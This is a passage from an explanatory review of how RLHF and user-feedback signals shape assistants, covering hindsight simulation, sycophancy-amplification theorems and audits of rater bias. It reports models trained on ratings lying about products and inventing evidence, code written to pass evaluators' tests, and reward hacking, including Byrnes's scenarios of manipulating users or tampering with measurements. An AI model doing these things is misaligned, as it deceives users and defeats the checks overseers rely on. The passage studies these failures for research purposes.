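Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, turn the distinction into mathematics for assistants that give advice. Such an assistant doesn't buy the product or take the course it recommends. The user does, and how well that goes depends on the facts and on what the user decides. Let *s* be the state of the world after the conversation, such as which televisions have which resolution, and let *z* be the user's state of mind. EU(*s*, *z*) is then the utility the user can expect if the facts are *s* and the user acts on *z*. Liang and colleagues define two ways to average it:

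- foresight value: the average of EU(*s*, *z*) over the states that the user believes possible, with probabilities *b*(*s* | *z*)
- hindsight value: the average of EU(*s*, *z*) over states drawn from a separate model of the world, with probabilities *P*(*s*)

A rating at the end of a conversation reflects the foresight value. The user's state of mind affects this value in two ways, by determining what the user will do and how well the user expects it to go. An answer can therefore earn a higher rating by leading to a better decision or by making the user more optimistic about a bad one. The user's state of mind affects the hindsight value only through the decision. For example, a false claim about a television can affect the hindsight value by changing what the customer buys, but the television's actual resolution stays the same.

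The probabilities *P*(*s*) don't have to be accurate for this to help. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate what happens after the user's decision, and show the evaluator this outcome before asking for a rating. The simulation will contain mistakes, but the assistant cannot make them more favourable by rephrasing its answer, as long as that answer is not in the simulator's prompt.

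The evaluator also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues define utility as a sum of rewards over time, in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, ignoring everything after *N* steps changes the difference in utility between two courses of action by at most

γ^(*N*+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the limit falls from 9 at *N* = 0 to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. With γ = 0.99, later effects count almost as much as early ones, and the limit is still about 60 out of a possible 100 after 50 steps. Brief hindsight is therefore enough to judge the purchase of a television but probably not a choice of career. The result also assumes that the evaluator correctly perceives what happens in those steps.

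### An honest and a false answer about a television

In the main experiment, a simulated customer asks a shop's chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a table of their features, which the customer cannot see. Liang and colleagues score the outcome as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the stated requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest adequate product divided by the price the customer paid

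In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three options has it. An honest chatbot says so, while a dishonest one claims that options A and C have 8K, leading the customer to buy the cheaper of the two.

| Answer | What the customer does | Utility the customer expects | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: none has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| False: A and C have 8K | Buys the cheaper of A and C | 1 | −1 |

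The false answer looks one point better than the honest one before delivery and one point worse afterwards. The customer in the table believes the chatbot completely, but a more sceptical customer who gives the claim a probability *q* of being true expects a value of *q* · 1 + (1 − *q*) · (−1) = 2*q* − 1. The false answer seems worth 0.2 at *q* = 0.6 and 0.8 at *q* = 0.9. An assistant therefore has more to gain from lying when people trust it more, for example because it has been reliable so far.

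A second example comes from models that Liang and colleagues trained. Televisions A and C had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively, while B cost $1,010 and had no stated resolution. The model trained on immediate ratings correctly listed A and C as suitable, but then recommended B as the cheapest television with 8K, and the customer bought it. If B turns out to lack 8K, the utility is −1. The model trained with hindsight recommended C, which gives a utility of 1,438 / 1,438 = 1, whereas buying A would have given 0.77.

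### What happened when models trained on each signal

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. For each kind of advice, they collected 10,000 training comparisons and tested on 1,200 further cases. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. In the "partial hindsight" condition, the simulated customers received limited information about the outcome, mainly whether the product they had bought met their requirement.

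The researchers used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer comparisons, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF with a reward model. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to between −1 and 1.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
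| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, though nearly all were very satisfied when they left the shop. The restaurant and course experiments showed the same pattern. Hindsight feedback made the average utility positive, even when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, which fits the argument that the simulation need not be very accurate.

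Immediate feedback did significantly more damage with PPO than with DPO. A likely reason is that with PPO the model keeps writing new answers during training, so it has more chances to make claims that the reward model overrates. A product that learns from deployment also keeps writing new answers, so it resembles PPO in this respect.

A company that tracked only satisfaction would have chosen the wrong model from this table, because the hindsight-trained versions' satisfaction scores are at most about half as high. In a study with 200 real people, the initial ratings of the two kinds of model were much closer. Each participant had a requirement to meet, questioned a version of Llama-3-8B by choosing from preset options, and decided whether to buy a product. They rated the service, learned whether the product was suitable if they had bought one, and then rated the service again.

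| Model trained on | First rating (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The researchers measured regret by asking buyers whether they would keep or return the product. Participants' first ratings of the model trained on immediate feedback had no significant correlation with how well they had done, so collecting more of those ratings would not have revealed the problem. First ratings of the hindsight-trained model did correlate with how well participants had done. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since immediate ratings can be informative about an honest assistant but become uninformative once training has taught it to mislead.

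These experiments show clearly that the mechanism exists, but they don't show how common it is. The chatbot had all the facts, and each customer had one absolute requirement and no way to check what the chatbot said, whereas many real shoppers can open the product page. The training feedback also came from a simulated customer. Its choices matched the majority choice of 30 people in each of the ten scenarios Liang and colleagues tested, but that is a small number of scenarios.

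They also tested whether the shopping training had affected the models on other tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the hindsight-trained model was more accurate than the one trained on immediate feedback. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented content, Llama-3-8B's question-answering accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after immediate feedback but was 58% after hindsight feedback. A test of how far answers shift with a user's stated preferences, where lower scores are less sycophantic, gave 0.685 for the original model, 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight feedback. All three tests favoured hindsight feedback over immediate feedback, but the differences in sycophancy were tiny. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined the same RLHF-trained models for indifference to truth and also concluded that the training encourages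 it. Because it reused the models, its result is not an independent replication.

### Raters who cannot check the answer

Liang and colleagues' customers could not have caught the chatbot's lies. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested whether training also misleads people who have the evidence but little time to check it. They gave 35 paid evaluators three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right, using a long passage and a model's argument for the answer it chose. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

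The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task and compared it with the same model before RLHF. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people check programs. The last two columns of the table give the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

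| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the students thought of. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%, but the students' tests found errors only in the original model's program. The students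 spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) but still made more mistakes in judging them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was for some time a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to deceive. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then found serious problems in its code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to 482. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. Because of these problems, the model could not learn to answer correctly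 and could only improve how correct its answers sounded. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model picked the same letter for about 98% of questions.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model after fixing these faults. They provided the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They had the computing budget for only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault, since about a third of its problem descriptions were cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because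 real evaluators with little time can't check long documents either.

The criticism greatly weakens the 2024 paper as evidence about RLHF with paid annotators, whom a developer can give the relevant documents and enough time. It applies less to training on user reactions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom or a tax rule, like the reward model without the passage, can often judge whether the explanation sounds right but not whether it is correct. Chandna and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in real products, and doubt only that this experiment shows how often optimising for annotator feedback does so.

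### Where consequences are the weaker signal

Real outcomes usually take much longer to arrive than ratings and depend on many things besides the model's answers. Suppose that a change to a tutoring assistant raises the share of students who pass an exam from 60% to 62%. To distinguish this from chance at two standard errors, a developer would need about 4,800 students with each version and would have to wait until the exam. Parents, teachers and the difficulty of the exam also affect the result. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and refers to one answer. Cursor's five-hour update cycle works because programmers react within the hour, and a developer who waited for final outcomes could not update nearly as often.

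Many outcomes also go unobserved. In Liang and colleagues' human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer wrongly told that no suitable product existed would leave satisfied and never find out. Buyers learned only about the product they had chosen. A hindsight-trained model once told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 one also had them. The utility was 770 / 950 = 0.81, and the purchase met the requirement, so the customer had no reason to complain. Hindsight feedback therefore penalizes false promises more reliably than missed opportunities, and a model trained on it could become too cautious.

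*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) points out that even when a software agent clearly fails, the environment's response records what happened but does not specify a better action. The paper's method has a model reassess each action in light of the task and the observed result, and trains on the reassessment. Kleine Buening and colleagues do much the same with the user's next message. An error message is more reliable evidence of failure than a user's annoyance, but in both cases the model has to work out what it should have done, and it can get this wrong.

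For some requests, the user's reaction is the outcome. If someone wants a bedtime story to be funnier or an explanation to be less formal, no later event will show more reliably whether the model succeeded. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user who asked for a pasta recipe wanted it vegan, which no instrument would have registered. Silver and Sutton can accept this, because a reader who reports enjoying a story has already experienced the result. Many requests, though, depend on both the user's reaction and later events. A job applicant can judge whether a cover letter sounds like them, but only the employer's response shows whether it was persuasive.

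Measured outcomes are also proxies. Exam results stand in for knowledge of Spanish, and step counts for fitness. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the training system ran each program and based the reward on whether it passed two tests. This reward is a grounded consequence by Silver and Sutton's definition, not an opinion, yet training on it produced programs that passed more simple tests without being correct more often. Rewarding the full set of tests worked much better. A narrow measurement of a real outcome can therefore fail in the same way as a rating, and how much of the outcome a signal covers may matter as much as whether it comes from a person.

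### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on making reinforcement learning systems safe, thinks this problem is fatal to Silver and Sutton's proposal. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he considers how a very capable system could maximise the reward in each of their examples. It could raise the step count by strapping the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or get a good Spanish result by bribing whoever runs the exam. Adding user feedback to the reward doesn't solve this, because the system could pressure or manipulate people into giving positive feedback.

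Byrnes does not think that bi-level optimisation helps either. He imagines a reward function in which the user's feedback tunes a hundred coefficients, one for each measured quantity. If every setting of the coefficients rewards some dangerous behaviour, no method of choosing among them can find a safe one. He calls this space of settings a "100-dimensional snake pit". He expects that developers will keep correcting the failures they notice, and that this will work until a system can plan well enough to anticipate the corrections and avoid them.

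Silver had discussed a version of the problem on a podcast before Byrnes wrote his essay. He suggested that a system with the goal of supporting human well-being could respond to signs of distress and change its combination of measures before it did much harm. He said he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed a great deal of research. Byrnes replies that the system could game distress signals too. A reader of the essay suggested that developers will have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems, so they will have the tools by the time they need them. Byrnes expects developers to train away flagrant cheating because it is easy to detect, but this would not prove that they had solved the general problem.

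Byrnes also considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would leave a system little reason to make elaborate plans against its users, but it would also prevent the long-term learning that Silver and Sutton want. Hindsight feedback faces the same trade-off. Liang and colleagues' mathematical analysis supports using a long horizon because it captures more of what happens to the user, but Byrnes's argument implies that a long horizon also rewards more ways of controlling what happens.

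Byrnes is writing about future systems that learn almost everything through reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models are different because most of their behaviour comes from imitating human text, and he doesn't claim that they are secretly plotting. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he gives another reason to expect trouble from the future systems, which is that developers write their reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. His argument therefore has little bearing on whether a chatbot should learn from thumbs ratings or from returned televisions this year. For models of limited ability, some signals are clearly safer than others, as the difference between utilities of −0.71 and 0.18 shows. But his narrower point still applies to these models, because switching from approval to outcomes changes which mistakes can get a model rewarded, and developers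 have to look for the new ones.

### Common signals in order

The table orders six common signals roughly by how much of an answer's effect has happened by the time the developer records them.

| Signal | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's score | A stranger's judgement of the text, often made with guidelines and sometimes with reference material | The user's situation and everything that happens afterwards |
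| Thumbs-up | That a user liked the answer enough to click | Whether the answer was true or useful, and the reactions of the many users who never click |
| Accepted edit | That a programmer chose to put the suggestion into the code | Whether the programmer read it carefully and whether it works |
| Edit still present later | That the suggestion survived some further work on the code | Faults that have not surfaced, and code that nobody has looked at since |
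| Passed test | That the program behaved correctly on particular inputs | Other inputs, readability, and whether the test checks what the user needs |
| User's later regret | The user's judgement after living with the result | Better options the user never learned about, harm to other people, and users who never report back |

The table's order does not rank the signals by overall value. An annotator with the right documents and an hour can find a false statement that a user would never notice, and a test result arrives long before a user regrets anything. The signals in the upper half of the table are also far more plentiful. A slight preference for agreement in them gives agreeing answers a higher average reward, and training amplifies that gap. Even signals further down can be exploited. For example, a model could make its edits last longer by writing code that programmers are afraid to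 change.

Follow-up messages can fall almost anywhere in this order. "That can't be right" is an immediate reaction, while "I ran it and it deleted half the table" reports a consequence. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues treats both as text that may change the model's assessment of its earlier answer. A developer could separate them before training and give more weight to messages that describe what happened, although users can be wrong about what happened too.

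## How training amplifies a preference for agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that training can amplify raters' preference for agreement. It found that people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Some kinds of sycophancy increased when the researchers optimised Anthropic's Claude 2 more strongly against a reward model. The study did not establish when optimisation has this effect or how large the effect should be. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out both for one round of training.

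Sycophancy can be defined using prompts in which the user states or implies something false. Each possible answer either agrees with the user or corrects the mistake, and a model's sycophancy is its average probability of agreeing. Errors that the model would make without any hint from the user are excluded because they reflect a lack of competence.

### One round on a fixed reward

For any single prompt *x*, the RLHF objective of reward minus a KL penalty has an exact solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward:

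π_new(*y* | *x*) = π_base(*y* | *x*) · e^(β·*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

Here π_base is the model before the round, *r* is the reward, and *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. β now stands for the strength of optimisation, which is one divided by the penalty coefficient in the usual RLHF formula, so a higher β lets the model move further from π_base. Algorithms such as PPO only approximate this solution.

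Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and 30% of the model's answers agree. Suppose also that every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one, and that β is 1. These numbers are invented. Only differences in reward matter, so we can set the reward for correcting answers to 0.

- agreeing answers: 0.3 × e^0.5 = 0.495
- correcting answers: 0.7 × e^0 = 0.7

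The sum is 1.195, and 0.495 / 1.195 is about 0.41, so one round raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 41%. With β at 2 the share would reach 54%, and with β at 4 it would reach 76%. In the standard reward-model formula, a lead of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer over a correcting one in 62% of comparisons, so it does not require raters with a strong preference for agreement.

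### When agreement grows and when it shrinks

Rewards usually vary within each group of answers. The general result is a covariance theorem. If *A* is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, then

change in agreement = Cov(*A*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*

where the covariance is over the answers that the model gave before the round. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to have above-average values of e^(β*r*). With two groups, the formula becomes

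change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

where *p* is the original share of agreeing answers, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of e^(β*r*) among agreeing and correcting answers. In the example, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.649 − 1) / 1.195 = 0.114, the same 11 points as before.

When β is small, e^(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, and the change is approximately

β · *p*(1 − *p*) · reward gap

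The reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers, on prompts where the user is wrong. Weak optimisation makes the model more sycophantic if the gap is positive and less sycophantic if it is negative. The approximation gives 10.5 points in the example. Across many prompts, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the sign of the average of *p*(1 − *p*) times the gap. A few prompts with large positive gaps can outweigh many on which the reward slightly favours correction.

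Under strong optimisation, the average reward can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall, because e^(β*r*) gives enormous weight to the highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, which the following numbers illustrate. Every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 5% score 4. The correcting answers average 0.2, so the gap in average reward favours agreement. If 30% of answers agree before training, that share rises to 35% when β is 0.5, but falls to 24% when β is 1 and 2% when β is 2. Conversely, if a few flattering answers score extremely well, strong optimisation can make a model more sycophantic even though corrections score higher on average, and a developer who checks only average rewards would miss this.

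### Why a certain model hardly moves

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the model gives both kinds of answer equally often and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind. In the table, the reward advantage is fixed at 0.5 and β at 1, and only the starting share varies.

| Agreeing answers before | After one round | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | +0.6 |
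| 10% | 15.5% | +5.5 |
| 30% | 41.4% | +11.4 |
| 50% | 62.2% | +12.2 |
| 90% | 93.7% | +3.7 |
| 99% | 99.4% | +0.4 |

A model that almost always corrects mistakes is therefore fairly safe from a moderately biased reward, since training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. Strong optimisation can still make agreement common. If β times the reward advantage were 5 instead of 0.5, training would raise the share in the top row from 1% to 60%.

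A model is protected by staying certain when the user makes a claim, which is different from knowing the answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured both on multiple-choice questions, using 13 checkpoints of open models. When a user merely objected to a correct answer, models with only pretraining largely kept it. Every post-trained checkpoint gave it up more often than its pretrained version did, at every level of initial certainty. When the objection named another option, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. A model can therefore be nearly certain when a neutral user asks but evenly split when the user objects, which is where *p*(1 − *p*) is largest.

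### How biased comparisons create the gap

The reward model learns its scores from comparisons, and only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can separate the scores of the two groups. Shapira and colleagues therefore define the raters' bias as the average of log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] over these mixed pairs, where *P* is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the standard formula describes the raters correctly, and the reward model has enough data and capacity, this average equals the reward gap. Raters who choose agreement 62% of the time produce a gap of 0.5. At 55% the gap is 0.2, and one round would raise the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 34%.

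Even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons, a reward model can learn to prefer correction if raters decisively reject a few of the agreeing answers. Suppose that raters prefer nine in ten agreeing answers to a correction 60% of the time, and the rest, perhaps because they are dangerous, only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are −0.09, so the reward model learns a small preference for correction.

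Real reward models fit their raters imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is at least the raters' bias minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the error is 0.02 and the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the subtracted term is about 0.22, so a bias of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at least about 0.28.

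Balancing the data politically does not remove this bias, because the bias favours whatever the user believes. Raters can reward agreement with two users who are wrong in opposite directions. Ordinary quality control may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and discarding the ratings they disagree on will not remove it.

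### The gap in actual reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, including the one about muscle and fat. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the model's previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing answers when told to support the user's view and 64 correcting answers when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

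Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Correcting answers scored higher on the other 60 to 70%, so optimisation should make a model more truthful on most of the prompts and more sycophantic on a large minority.

The researchers tested this prediction with best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* answers and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. No weights change, but a larger *N* means stronger optimisation. The change in agreement is exactly

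*N* · Cov(*A*, *U*^(*N*−1))

where *U* is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny lead can have a large effect if it is consistent. In the 30% example, every agreeing answer outranks every correcting one, and the best of four is a correction only if all four are. Agreement rises to 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%, and a lead of 0.01 would have the same effect as one of 0.5.

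Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap, then applied best-of-*N* to a second model, which had not supplied any of the scored answers. Sycophancy rose with *N* on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. Selecting by score is almost certain to favour the kind of answer that scores higher, so the result is informative mainly because the sign carried over from one model's answers to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it, although this compares only one pair of checkpoints.

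The 30 to 40% figure is less well supported than the theorems. The two sets of instructions probably produced answers that differed in tone as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models, for which the figure may differ. Some prompts also fit the definition poorly. In one published example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which leaves nothing to correct.

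### What human raters preferred

Shapira and colleagues inferred a bias in people from measurements of reward models. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined the human choices directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study published in October 2026. They point out that agreement is often right, because users make many valid claims. They therefore count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, where the model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correction or qualification.

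The study used three datasets. The first contains votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers play the user. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four answers, which Meta split into pairs. A language model judged whether each user's claims were valid and rated every answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The agreeability gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

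| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Agreeability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

The gaps are often largest where agreement is appropriate. For valid factual claims, they were about 14% in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, they were +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to +2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also disliked needless contradiction. In Chatbot Arena, the answers they preferred were 4.1 points less likely to challenge a user who was right.

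Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement. However, the last set of gaps looks small mainly because 80 to 87% of pairs were ties, in which both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. Ties contribute nothing to the bias that Shapira and colleagues define. Where only one answer agreed inappropriately, Meta's figures imply that raters chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Those rates roughly correspond to reward gaps of 0.3, 0.2 and nearly zero. With β at 1, a model that starts at 30% agreement would move to about 37%, 35% and 30%. This estimate ignores every other difference between the answers, but it suggests that a bias that looks negligible across a whole dataset can still have a noticeable effect where it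 applies.

The two papers therefore conflict little about the mechanism. The theorems describe what happens if the reward has a gap, and Meta's audit cannot refute them because Meta did not train any model on the human preferences. The papers differ more about the cause. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to raters who favour agreement with false beliefs, but Meta found only a weak and uneven tendency of that kind. The Meta study also suggests how a gap could arise without this tendency. If users are usually right, agreeing answers usually deserve their higher ratings, and a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. The main theorems exclude this because they let the reward model learn scores separately for each prompt, whereas a real one has to generalise across prompts. Training on user signals carries the same risk, even if most thumbs-up go to correct answers.

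### Automated judges and user profiles

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as a reason to use feedback from explicit rules or other models, which might avoid human bias. Meta's second experiment shows that such feedback can have the same problem. The researchers chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, because judges who stress them tend to favour sycophantic answers. They then had a language model write grading instructions for these values. The instructions never mention sycophancy, but those for social harmony reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A second set of instructions favoured the opposite of each value.

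They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each set of instructions separately. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, and those trained to show its opposite did so in 36.9%, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500, which fits the prediction that more optimisation amplifies a fixed bias. But stressing the values added only 2 points compared with a neutral judge. Twenty random values moved sycophancy in both directions, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary grading instructions increase it.

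Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the largest effect without changing any weights. They put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before a message written in that user's voice, as an assistant with stored memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. Invented users reveal their views more plainly than most real ones, so the effect in real products is probably smaller. Still, a product that combines memory with training on user reactions would start each update from a higher share of agreeing answers.

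### When the person who asked also rates

Raters might favour agreement because a supportive answer seems kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same mistaken belief and choose the answer that confirms it. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent raters.

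User signals nearly always come from the person who asked. A user who wrote that muscle can turn into fat may click thumbs-down on a correction that an independent annotator may know is right. If the conjecture is right, learning from deployment is therefore riskier than ordinary RLHF. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and no one seems to have directly compared users with independent annotators on the same prompts yet.

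The indirect evidence is mixed. Meta's +23.4% gap for invalid moral claims comes from Chatbot Arena, where real users vote. The −2.3% gap comes from Community Alignment. For that dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) had at least ten people rate each of 2,582 prompts, so most of those ratings cannot have come from the prompt's author. This difference fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and choice of answers. Over all claims, however, the paid crowdworkers of HH-RLHF favoured agreement slightly more than the visitors to Chatbot Arena.

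Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments that come closer to testing whether a personal stake increases the preference for sycophantic responses. In one, 804 people read about an invented conflict and an AI's response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, so a personal stake made no visible difference. But the comparison is imperfect, because the researchers asked the first group to take the perspective of the user in the story, and the second group had a whole conversation instead of reading a single answer.

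Another experiment suggests that training on user ratings may preserve existing sycophancy more than it adds to it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave nearly 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which differed only in their instructions. In a separate test with a user who kept arguing for wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic one. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the ordinary one. Training on such ratings might therefore do little to increase flattery but clearly discourage a model from correcting people more often. However, the participants discussed policy questions or worked on emails,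 so their ratings don't measure the reward gap on false claims.

### Sycophancy that precedes preference training

Ratings cannot explain all sycophancy, because much of it is present before developers use any. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy scores they would have after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and otherwise left it unchanged or lowered it. The covariance theorem allows this mixed result, since a gap can have either sign.

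Three of the four increases were in one model family, OLMo 3, and a second study examined how it acquires the behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training the model to imitate only the preferred answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did. Methods that learn from the contrast between better and worse answers, including KTO, increased the behaviour at least as much as DPO. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. The model seems to learn from small differences between the two sets of answers, even when the preferred ones are not openly sycophantic. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings supply the same kind of contrast, so a developer who inspects only the answers users liked could easily miss it.

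A deployed model has already gone through these stages, so its first update from user signals starts with whatever tendency to agree they left. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the models agreed in about 43 to 94% of cases at the end of training. Much of that range is far from certainty, so a biased reward could still do harm.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops one round from increasing sycophancy. Training subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim:

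corrected reward = *r* − λ · *A*

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(*m*₁ / *m*₀))

In the muscle claim example, log(1.649 / 1) / 1 = 0.5, so the penalty cancels the reward advantage and agreement stays at 30%. It doesn't fall below that because the penalty is meant only to prevent an increase. The resulting model is the closest in KL divergence to what RLHF would have produced, among all models that agree no more often than before. The penalty leaves the relative probabilities within each group of answers unchanged.

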